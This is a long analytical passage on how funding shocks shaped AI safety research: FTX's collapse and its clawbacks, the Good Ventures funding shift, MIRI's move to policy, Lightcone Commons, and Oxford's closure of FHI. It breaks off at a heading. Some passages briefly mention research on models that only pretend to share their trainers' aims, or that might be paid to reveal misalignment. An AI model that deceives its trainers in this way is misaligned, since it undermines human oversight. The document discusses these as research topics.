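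These falls did little immediate damage to alignment research, since most of the money hadn't been donated yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Even at its lowest price, Anthropic stock represented far more charitable money than the field has ever spent.

The falls matter sooner for donors who are already spending more because they expect more money later. In July Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected more money later from Good Ventures and others. It warned in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that much of this money depended on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive. It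 did not name the assets, but AI shares are the obvious candidate. In September it expanded its AI grants for a similar reason, wanting organizations to start growing before a possible influx of new donors, and also because AI was progressing rapidly.

Alignment groups have begun to hire accordingly. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and BlueDot plans to grow from 20 people to about 50. Their current grants should last two or three years. But if AI shares are low when those grants run out, the new donors may have much less to give and AI companies may be cutting their own safety teams, so having several funders would protect a group less than it seems to now.

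## What did the collapse of FTX do to alignment research?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, ending a charitable fund that had given perhaps $32 million to AI safety in less than nine months. Because the bankruptcy had nothing to do with the quality of alignment research, it is a better test than most events of what happens when a donor disappears. The effect is still hard to isolate, because the fund had little time to create lasting positions and because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which changed the field for unrelated reasons.

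### The Future Fund

FTX's co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money for the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could distribute up to $1 billion, according to *Announcing the Future Fund*.

The fund made grants unusually fast. It gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to recommend grants as they saw fit, and staff typically reviewed their choices within 72 hours. About 60 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth about $20 million, and 60 of these came from the outsiders' recommendations. A researcher with an odd idea could therefore get money by convincing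 one acquaintance who could recommend grants. Getting money through the fund's open call was much harder, as only 69 of more than 1,700 applications succeeded.

The $32 million figure is an estimate of AI safety grants up to August 2022. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces $18.7 million to named recipients. The rest may be small grants that are hard to trace, or projects that only some people would count as AI safety. The $32 million estimate roughly agrees with *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which cites a New York Times report that FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to AI-related organizations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which leaves about $30 million.

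The fund's giving across all causes reached about $160 million by September. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* treats this as a launch pledge and compares it with the $18.7 million, as if FTX had paid only a small part of what it promised. But the $160 million also covers pandemics, economic growth and the fund's other causes, so the comparison doesn't show how much grant money went unpaid. Slightly better evidence comes from the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page, which puts the grants it made at around $100 million, less than the $132 million announced by June. Some of the difference could be money that never arrived, or the two figures could count different things.

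The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

The collapse also affected university researchers. ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's news page, summarizes a Reuters report that at least 20 researchers at top universities had won more than $100,000 each for work on AI and other subjects. Some never received the money, and others were trying to return it before a court ordered them to.

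### Repaying the money

A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. It can do this even to a charity that accepted a gift in good faith, and having spent the gift on charitable work may not protect the charity. So researchers whose grants arrived before the collapse could not safely spend the money, and those who had already spent it might have to pay it back.

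The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had an easier time than many grantees. It had received $1.25 million from FTX and still had most of it. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it, less legal and administrative costs. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research groups, also returned all its FTX funds.

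Effective Ventures, which was the umbrella charity for several projects in effective altruism, paid back far more. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has led many people into AI safety. Effective Ventures' British and American charities paid FTX's estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. The British charity's share was $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024).

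That settlement also affected how Effective Ventures was organized. It decided to turn its projects, including 80,000 Hours, into independent charities because the events had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many projects within one legal structure. It expected this to take one to two years. The career advice that 80,000 Hours gives can bring recruits to several camps at once.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, fared much worse. It had received around $4 million and spent almost all of it before the collapse. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, says it offered the estate about $700,000 out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate rejected this without a counter-offer and sued. Its claim also included a $1 million property deposit that Habryka says Lightcone never owned.

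Lightcone was in the red until about the third quarter of 2023. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, and it declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. These are one party's statements during a lawsuit, but they suggest that whether an organization returned FTX money depended more on what it had left in the bank than on its willingness to return it. ARC's decision to return the money was generous, but it put little strain on ARC's finances.

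Before taking the grants, Habryka had warned colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty. In a comment under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, he explained that he expected FTX's money to give Lightcone more freedom to pursue its own aims and to leave more of the other donors' money for everyone else. Having a second large donor was useful even to people who distrusted Bankman-Fried, because it made them less dependent on the first.

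Less is known about two of the largest AI grantees. In October 2023 the estate told a court it wanted information about $6.5 million given to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Redwood Research received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022. It is unclear how the inquiry into CAIS ended or whether Redwood returned any money.

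Many recipients of small grants probably escaped lawsuits because suing them would have cost too much. The estate's lawyers gave that reason for not pursuing many of the people who had received FTX money through Effective Ventures, according to court papers discussed in *Habryka's Quick takes*. Most American recipients whom the estate had not already sued were safe after November 2024, when the two-year deadline for new claims expired. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* notes an exception for anyone who had signed an agreement extending the deadline. One recipient reports in a comment there that they then gave their whole grant to global health charities.

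### The shares in Anthropic

FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic was more than 15 times the estimated total of its AI safety grants. Some of the money went to alignment research, because it helped pay the salaries of Anthropic employees working on interpretability and scalable oversight. But Anthropic also trains commercial models and needs a great deal of computing power, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as alignment funding.

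The bankruptcy did not force Anthropic to pay this money back, because FTX had received shares in exchange and its estate could recover the money by selling them to others. The estate also had good reason to wait, since Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and Google up to $2 billion in October. ABI reported that FTX then asked the court to approve procedures that would let it sell at "the most optimal and appropriate time". The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid.

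A grant gives the donor nothing to sell, so if the donor goes bankrupt, its estate can recover the money only from the recipient. A nonprofit that has spent the grant on salaries and rent has little to return. This is why FTX's bankruptcy could put Lightcone in court while Anthropic's researchers kept their jobs.

A company that raises money by selling shares normally has to offer investors a return, and it may not like whoever buys a failed investor's stake. Anthropic was also lucky in its timing. If FTX's estate had been forced to sell its shares during a slump, it might have recovered much less and made new investors nervous. Even so, FTX's failure hardly affected the funding of camps whose members worked at AI companies, while camps that relied on grants had to find another donor.

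### The shortage of 2023

The collapse also hurt people FTX had not funded, because FTX's grantees now applied to the same few donors as they did. Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from people whose FTX grants had fallen through. It also paused most new commitments in its programme for the long-term future while it worked out a higher standard for grants, under which a project that would have qualified a year earlier could be rejected. It resumed making commitments in early 2023.

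FTX's collapse was only one cause of the tighter funding. Open Philanthropy's own capital had fallen over the previous year, so it might have become stricter about grants anyway. The Long-Term Future Fund reported in September 2023 that it would be $450,000 a month short for the next six months. Part of that gap came from a change at Open Philanthropy, which had stopped funding it directly and begun matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, so that the two could become more independent.

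In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers, who had complained for years of too few good people and projects, were now mostly short of money. He said the shift had happened within the past month or two. Most of his evidence was word of mouth, but there were other signs of pressure on funding. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million to give, received around 600 applications, and the Nonlinear Network, another new scheme, received around 500. These totals do not show how many applications deserved funding.

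At Open Philanthropy, the shortage was of staff to evaluate grants. In September 2023 it had only one grantmaker working primarily on technical AI safety, and its staff could not evaluate every plausible AI-related application. A small group could therefore go unfunded even when the largest donor had money to spare, because nobody had time to read its proposal. FTX had given a network of outsiders their own budgets, which was one way around this problem, but that network disappeared along with the money.

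Several small funds tried to replace FTX's funding. Manifund gave individual regrantors about $2 million to distribute, and the Foresight Institute offered a little over $1 million for AI safety. Together with Lightspeed and a group of donors interested in other causes, they committed $8.5–9.7 million for 2023, less than a third of FTX's estimated AI safety grants. Some of this money wasn't new, since Jaan Tallinn, Lightspeed's main backer, was also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

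A July 2023 projection put major donors' spending on AI safety that year about 30% below its 2022 level. Some people doubted it at the time because they thought it underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving, but later figures make it believable. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, SFF about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million, for a total of $80 million. A 30% fall to that level implies a 2022 total of 80 ÷ 0.7, or about $114 million. Subtracting $32 million for FTX, up to $18 million for SFF and about $4 million for the Long-Term Future Fund leaves about $60 million for Open Philanthropy in 2022. That is plausible, since *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $81.7 million in Open Philanthropy grants for technical safety alone in 2021.

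The fall in funding becomes a rise if the total includes the £100 million that the British government promised in April 2023. But that money was for a new government team, so it did little to help, for example, an independent researcher in California who had just lost a grant.

### Did any camp shrink?

FTX had spread its AI grants across several camps. Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, received $5 million, and Cornell University received $1.5 million for alignment theory. CAIS and Redwood worked with real models. No camp seems to have relied on FTX alone, which is unsurprising because FTX had only recently become a donor.

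Redwood kept working despite a steep drop in new funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that its grants from Open Philanthropy rose from $9.4 million in 2021 to $10.7 million in 2022, then fell to $5.3 million in 2023. With the FTX grant included, the 2022 total was $17.3 million, so Redwood's new money from these two donors fell by almost 70% in a year, though some of the earlier grants may have covered 2023 as well. In 2023 Redwood also set out its research programme on AI control, now an established line of work. CAIS received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April of that year.

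In the records behind *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the Future Fund is the only organization that closed in 2022 or 2023. The same records list 24 new organizations in 2024, more than in any other year. The collapse probably did the most harm to groups that never opened and people who gave up and took jobs elsewhere, and records of this kind miss both. Nearly half of the Future Fund's grants by June 2022 were for less than $50,000, enough for one person to study or do research for some months, and a person with no employer was least able to wait for another donor.

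The $32 million loss was large for AI safety, which had roughly 300 full-time technical researchers in September 2022. It came to more than $100,000 per researcher. Yet the number of AI safety papers rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

Part of the 2023 increase may reflect work that people had begun, or been paid for, before the collapse, but that cannot explain the growth in 2024. ChatGPT is a better explanation, because it gave academics a new kind of system to study and a public that wanted to know whether it was safe. Many of these researchers already had university or company salaries and had never applied to FTX. The count also comes from a keyword search, so it includes researchers who only began to describe their work as safety. The total could therefore have grown even if the collapse harmed the smaller community that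 lived on grants, and it might have grown faster if FTX had survived.

The camps' shares of the literature changed, but FTX's collapse is a poor explanation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The early figure is unreliable if it rests on a few dozen papers, and a camp can lose share just because others grow. Still, the total number of safety papers would have had to grow about 29-fold for the number of agent foundations papers to hold steady. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* dates the start of the camp's decline to 2020 and 2021, before the FTX Future Fund opened, when donors stopped finding abstract theories of agents convincing. Interpretability also lost share, from 55.9% to 32.5%, although its papers became far more numerous. The gains were in work on attacking or constraining models, such as robustness and safeguards,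 and *Whose Safety?* links them to the spread of chatbots.

Collins would expect a school to lose members some time after losing its material base. The FTX episode gives that prediction little support but doesn't refute it, because most of the established groups kept their organizational base and found at least some replacement money. The field mainly lost growth it had been counting on. People who had expected several hundred million dollars a year from FTX had to shelve their plans, and growth that never happened doesn't show up as a drop in the number of papers.

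A better test would compare people who had received their FTX grants by early November 2022 with people whose grants the staff had approved but not yet paid. The payment date probably had little to do with the quality of the proposal. Ganguli made a similar comparison between Soviet scientists on either side of an eligibility rule. This test would still understate the value of the money, because those who had received it spent the next two years wondering whether they would have to give it back.

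## What happens to a camp when its main donor changes priorities?

In June 2024, 19 months after FTX went bankrupt, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work. Unlike FTX, it had plenty of money and expected to give more in the following years. The groups that lost their grants could see that Good Ventures was still funding similar work elsewhere.

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures decided whether to fund them. Moskovitz says he deferred on these choices "for a really long time". After June 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff could judge a project excellent but be unable to fund it without another donor.

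### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures said it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. It explained that it had added many areas in a couple of years and each took up its leaders' time, so it wanted fewer areas that its leaders believed in more strongly. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

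Neither organization published a list, but Habryka named the areas he knew of: the rationalist community, the moral status of digital minds, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, human genetic engineering, and right-leaning politics. Rationalists are people who try to reason more accurately, and many read LessWrong, Lightcone's forum. Much of alignment research grew out of their discussions.

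The political item is the most doubtful. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* (2024), a discussion among grantees and onlookers, one commenter called the claim false. Another pointed to three grants for the Niskanen Center's work on immigration and a 2021 grant to part of the American Conservative Union. The 2021 grant came before the change, so it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy would fund afterwards. The second commenter thought the real objection was to racist views that some people in rationalist circles tolerate.

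A small share of a large donor's budget can be nearly all of a small group's funding. If Good Ventures gave $600 million in a year, for example, 5% would be $30 million, enough to support ten groups that each spend $3 million. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which works to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, reported in the 2024 discussion that Open Philanthropy supplied 80–90% of its funding. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fill the gap until the end of 2026, or about one extra year.

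The Navigation Fund also took over funding for Wild Animal Initiative and the insect research of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. These groups had a new donor within months, but only for a limited time. Groups that had lost the same main donor and worked on a subject with no second donor were worse off.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologized to the affected grantees and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had helped create it. He said its staff had discouraged him for years from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants, which were meant to bring in other donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry if that had happened. He had thought FTX's arrival was the start of a field with many funders, and became preoccupied with the problem once FTX was gone.

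### The quarrel over reputation

Habryka accused Open Philanthropy of protecting its reputation by narrowing what people could work on. A foundation that leaves a subject would normally still fund a group's other work, but Habryka said Open Philanthropy kept something like a blacklist, so a group that did any significant amount of unwelcome work could lose all its funding, however good the rest was. He named Lightcone, two summer programmes for talented students, and several Czech groups as examples, and said Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the policy to him.

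This would affect far more work than the 5% suggests. A group that depends on one donor has good reason to drop a risky project before anyone objects to it, and nobody records the projects it decides not to start. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a "chilling effect" on people at Open Philanthropy and those around them. He said he did not intend this and would try to reduce it.

Moskovitz rejected the idea that he cared only about public relations. He had at first agreed with a summary by Habryka that listed reputation among several concerns, but he took this back when readers ignored the others. He said that capital had come to feel almost unlimited, while energy, attention and political influence had not. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens or pigs, and each such area took him some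 effort to defend. "It is not a lot of $s in itself, but it keeps building," he wrote.

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money paid for. He did not want to discover again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He blamed the rationalists' habit of judging an idea separately from its associations, which he thought made room for such people. Habryka considered that habit part of the intellectual honesty that had made the community useful.

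Someone suggested that Good Ventures could give a large endowment to an independent fund and let the fund decide how to spend it. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He said San Franciscans blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney he had not voted for, because a 2019 grant went to a group that later backed the man. Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but he still wanted one because it would have given grantees a funder whose decisions Moskovitz did not control.

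Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about how the cuts would affect other donors. Moskovitz thought the movement had become less appealing to them as it took on stranger subjects. Habryka thought strange subjects had attracted several existing donors, including Tallinn and Buterin, and that the field would lose money and talent if it gave up those subjects. Later funding doesn't show who was right, because rising AI share prices brought in so much new money.

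Berger's own reply was narrower. When Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants and called this a huge shift, Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said that "huge" was a judgment call. Given that concession, funding clearly depended on the donor's willingness to be associated with a project as well as on the project's expected results. But the effects of this change are harder to isolate than those of FTX's bankruptcy, because the rationalists' conduct partly caused it.

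### Lightcone without its largest institutional donor

Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* reproduces a record of two Open Philanthropy grants to Lightcone in September 2022, worth $4.5 million over two years. The site's own check of that record failed, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, the grants provided $2.25 million a year, close to Lightcone's average annual spending of about $2.3 million in the preceding years, excluding construction of Lighthaven, its Berkeley conference centre.

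The money would have run out about three months after Good Ventures' announcement. Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, later said that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for the field. He did not know whether his team would have renewed the grants, because Good Ventures withdrew before the team had decided. His statement is good evidence that a poor evaluation of the work was not the reason the funding ended.

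Lightcone turned to private donors. In 2025 it spent $3.1 million more than it earned from events, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. That shortfall included $1 million of mortgage interest on Lighthaven deferred from 2024. In December 2025 Habryka asked for about $2 million to keep the same operations going in 2026 and warned that Lightcone would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

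SFF could not simply replace Open Philanthropy. About half of its recommenders usually had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Tallinn had also helped provide $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement with FTX's estate. In return, Lightcone would receive only half of any future grants of Tallinn's money until the withheld half reached $1.29 million. The debt left by losing FTX as a donor therefore reduced what Lightcone could get to replace Open Philanthropy.

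Yet 2025 was LessWrong's busiest year, with nearly twice as many visitors as the year before. Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that drew more than 9 million views. Visitor numbers are a poor measure of a school's health, and some people came because AI was in the news. But the cut damaged other work. Habryka says Lightcone did less to improve the funding system because nobody would pay for it. He had earlier stopped developing Lightspeed Grants, largely because Open Philanthropy withdrew support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. The main donor's choices therefore also made it harder for its grantees to find other donors.

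### Research on digital minds

Digital minds research is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Berger named it as an area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Moskovitz said he regarded digital minds as within the circle of moral concern, but he worried that the subject would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, when an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being conscious. He hoped a different funder would support the work and take on explaining it.

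Habryka answered that a community trying to control artificial minds ought to ask whether those minds matter. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, gave a safety reason for studying them. If AI systems have preferences, people might be able to pay them to reveal that they are misaligned, but only if somebody first works out what they want. Another researcher, Wei Dai, doubted that this would work, because an AI would suspect a trick and its developers could in fact trick it more easily than make it an honest offer. Because the two subjects overlap, a donor would find it hard to stop funding work on digital minds without also cutting some alignment research.

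Rethink Priorities believed it had lost significant funding for this subject, although its representative in the 2024 discussion called that estimate speculative. Work on the subject kept growing. Eleos AI Research, a new organization, began working on it in late 2024, Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and Longview Philanthropy set up a fund for digital minds.

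On 1 October 2025, about sixteen months after its exit, Good Ventures said it would consider grants in this area again. It was also open to funding more right-of-centre work on AI policy and some macrostrategy, case by case. Open Philanthropy played down the change because it was already directing other donors' money to such work.

Macrostrategy had been similarly excluded. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote in *William MacAskill's Shortform* that because of the narrowed focus, his research group, Forethought, was unlikely to receive Good Ventures money for the time being. He said he probably disagreed with the decision but thought effective altruists had been very lucky to have Moskovitz and Tuna as donors.

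### What the donor chose to buy

Open Philanthropy also influenced the camps through the technical research it chose to fund. If its database is read as showing $28 million for technical safety in 2024, about $19 million (68%) went to evaluations, leaving $9 million for interpretability, theory and everything else. Some of the imbalance came from a single competition for tests of AI agents that it opened in late 2023, so one year's figures may exaggerate its preference for evaluations.

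In February 2025 the donor invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research. The call covered 21 areas, most of them experiments on language models, such as testing whether a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. It left some room for theory and for new ideas about aligning superintelligence, but researchers who could run experiments had many more ways to qualify than those who proved theorems about ideal agents. Some theorists have since found public money instead.

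A camp can receive a smaller share of a donor's budget and still get more money if the budget grows. The donor's technical spending reached $157 million in 2025. If evaluations had again received 68% of it, about $50 million would have been left for other technical work, more than the entire technical budget for 2024 by either published count. The donor's preferences probably mattered most when its technical budget was small.

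By then Open Philanthropy was looking for donors besides Good Ventures, and it changed its name to Coefficient Giving as part of that effort. Berger said in 2024 that the cuts had made the search more urgent. Moskovitz welcomed the search and offered to leave the board if that would make the organization more independent. Habryka was sceptical because he expected the staff to keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation even when spending someone else's money. He thought a large new donor would do better to hire away some of the staff and start a separate organization.

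Some of the newer funding is for projects that don't exist yet. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in 2026, seeks founders for ambitious safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns". A donor who pays founders can create jobs in a line of work before there is a camp to defend it.

### MIRI changes its mission

MIRI, the home of agent foundations, changed direction more sharply than any other alignment group, even though it had enough money to continue its existing research. Open Philanthropy first gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and made its largest grant, $7.7 million over two years, in 2020. By the end of that year, MIRI's leaders had concluded that their main research directions were not working out as they had hoped.

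The biggest gifts from cryptocurrency holders came after that. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in 2021, and Buterin gave about $4.4 million. The anonymous donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of its gift a year until 2024, which left about $5.6 million for later. This limit helped MIRI save money while its leaders decided what to do next.

MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022 as it scaled back alignment research. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that research there and elsewhere had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It had begun shifting to public warnings and policy research in 2023, and announced the new strategy in early 2024. It now wanted governments to suspend frontier AI research. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

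So a shortage of money did not force the change. It is also hard to argue that MIRI was chasing new money, because it said it did not know how many of its research funders would pay for communications and policy work. The largest donor was spending most of its technical money on evaluations at the time, and the easiest grants to get were for experiments on language models. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy would support a group campaigning publicly about AI only if the group agreed closely with the donor's goals.

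The camp's best-known institute, MIRI, withdrew most of its support from agent foundations while its finances were secure, which counts against a strong version of the claim that money decides which ideas prosper. The withdrawal is also a problem for Collins, who expects well-funded schools to keep their basic framework. A defender of Collins could reply that MIRI kept its basic position, that superintelligence would be lethal if built with current methods. MIRI gave up on its own remedy and became more insistent about the danger, and Collins says that criticism can push a school towards a more extreme version of its view.

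The reserves still mattered because they gave MIRI time. An institute with three months' money would have needed to find a funder for its new mission before it could hire anyone. MIRI could recruit communications staff, set up a governance team and write a book before finding out who would fund the work. In this case, money helped the institute act on a change of mind rather than protecting an old opinion.

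In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. By then, according to MIRI (2025), it had a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about seven full-time communications staff. It expected to end the year with $10 million after spending about $7.1 million. Its middle estimate of spending for 2026 was $8 million, so two years of reserves would require $16 million. It set a fundraising target of $6 million to cover the difference.

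MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was its most successful, though it raised $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and SFF gave $1.6 million in matching money. The 195 new donors gave 38% of the individual donations, and 155 returning donors gave the rest. The new mission had evidently attracted some supporters, though it is unclear how many earlier donors it had put off. A fall in cryptocurrency prices that autumn may also have kept some of MIRI's usual supporters from giving.

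Without further gifts, MIRI would have had about $13.4 million, enough for 20 months at the planned rate. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts in June. Moskovitz's gift was more than five times what all the individual donors had given in the fundraiser. With all the new money, MIRI had about $26 million, enough for more than three years.

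MIRI's 2026 budget, drawn up before the gifts, set aside $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which was mostly on governance but included a small amount of technical alignment work. MIRI did not use its improved position to rebuild its old programme, so more money for MIRI does not mean more money for agent foundations, even though outsiders often treat the two as one camp.

### The money comes back

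Moskovitz's money also returned to projects run by rationalists. Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors choose and fund grants together. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) listed Tallinn and Moskovitz among the biggest funders of the first round. Two years earlier, Habryka couldn't get money from Moskovitz for his own organization. He expected the round to distribute $15–25 million, and the estimate later rose to about $45 million. Lightcone Commons had decided the grants by November.

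Its rules address part of the 2024 quarrel. Each funder ranks projects, or ranks the evaluators whose advice they trust, and the software calculates who pays what. Suppose a funder with a $10 million budget is willing to give a project up to $150,000, and another with $5 million is willing to give up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller about $33,300. The larger funder then pays the last $50,000 alone. Funders don't have to pay for a project they dislike, but they can't block others from funding it.

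Lightcone benefits from this arrangement because Habryka charges a 3% platform fee, with discounts for large donors. The full fee on $45 million would be $1.35 million, about two-thirds of the $2 million Lightcone needed for the year. Lightcone would then depend on providing a service to wealthy donors, which may be steadier than asking them for grants. The arrangement does not show that Moskovitz resumed his support for Lightcone itself.

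Moskovitz and Tuna had far more to give after the rise in AI shares, and Good Ventures was speeding up its donations in general. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that commitments to global health charities alone would reach $4.5 billion over three years. But Moskovitz had said in 2024 that the scarce resource was attention, not capital, so more wealth does not explain why he would now give some of that attention to people who had exhausted him.

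The camp had changed as well. MIRI had replaced technical work that few outsiders could follow with a simple public demand, and warnings of extinction had become much more common in ordinary news coverage. Supporting MIRI was probably less risky for a donor's reputation in 2026 than in 2024. This fits Habryka's account, but it also fits Moskovitz's, because a cause that needs less explaining takes less of a donor's time.

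There is less evidence that Moskovitz changed his mind. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that he worries AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. That worry is close to MIRI's main message, but the newspaper also reports that AI has troubled him for years. He may have come to agree with MIRI, or MIRI may have moved towards a view he already held.

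The way the money returned suggests that the new arrangements mattered most. Lightcone Commons lets Moskovitz leave much of the choosing to evaluators and share the cost with other funders, which is roughly what he had asked for in 2024. His gift to MIRI was a single decision about an organization with a clear public position. Neither required Good Ventures to reopen a programme of grants to the rationalist community.

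The arrangement may not last if AI share prices fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Lightcone could then lose money from its platform's two biggest funders at once, along with the fees on their grants.

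## What happens to a line of research when its host closes the unit?

A research group can be shut down while it still has money. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford University centre where Nick Bostrom and his colleagues developed macrostrategy, closed in April 2024 without having spent much of its biggest grant. A month later OpenAI, which had no trouble raising money, disbanded the team it had created to work on controlling superintelligence.

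People often describe three different events as the end of a research programme. A host can close a unit, so that the staff have to find other jobs. It can merge the unit into other teams, so that the staff keep their jobs but lose their own manager, budget and power to hire. Or the unit can stay as it is while its researchers drop an approach they no longer believe in. Only the third is good evidence about the quality of the research.

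### Money that Oxford's institute could not spend

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 as a three-year project. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg was one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, and he warns that his history is not unbiased.

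FHI's funding improved greatly after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was the largest the Philosophy Faculty had ever received. FHI grew to about 40 staff, who squeezed desks into every available space.

The Faculty, which housed FHI and handled its administration, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Even small sums were slow to arrive. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into an account FHI could use.

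A hiring freeze does more damage to an institute that employs people on short contracts than to a department of tenured professors, which loses only the few who retire or move. FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended about 30% of them. At that rate, an institute with 40 people on three-year contracts would have 12 left after three years without hiring. FHI itself lost its lead researchers and many of its junior ones. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

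The Faculty's reasons for wanting this are less clear. Oxford called the decision "difficult" in a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell. In a statement that the Oxford Times reproduced, Bostrom blamed "a pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy", and pointed out that most of his research team were not philosophers. As FHI grew, it fitted less well in a philosophy faculty.

The scandals that some people suspect played a part in FHI's closure came too late to have caused the freeze, which began in 2020. FTX, whose founder was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022, and in January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. According to a former colleague, a senior member of staff who resigned in August 2021 had already blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise money on its bad relationship with the Faculty. The scandals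 may still have made it harder for FHI to find allies when it needed them.

Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He thinks the institute put too little effort into university politics, badly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take some of its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. The Faculty might add to this list. But neither side has said that the research had failed, so FHI is one of the field's clearest cases of a group that lost its organizational base for reasons other than money or results.

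### Where Oxford's researchers went

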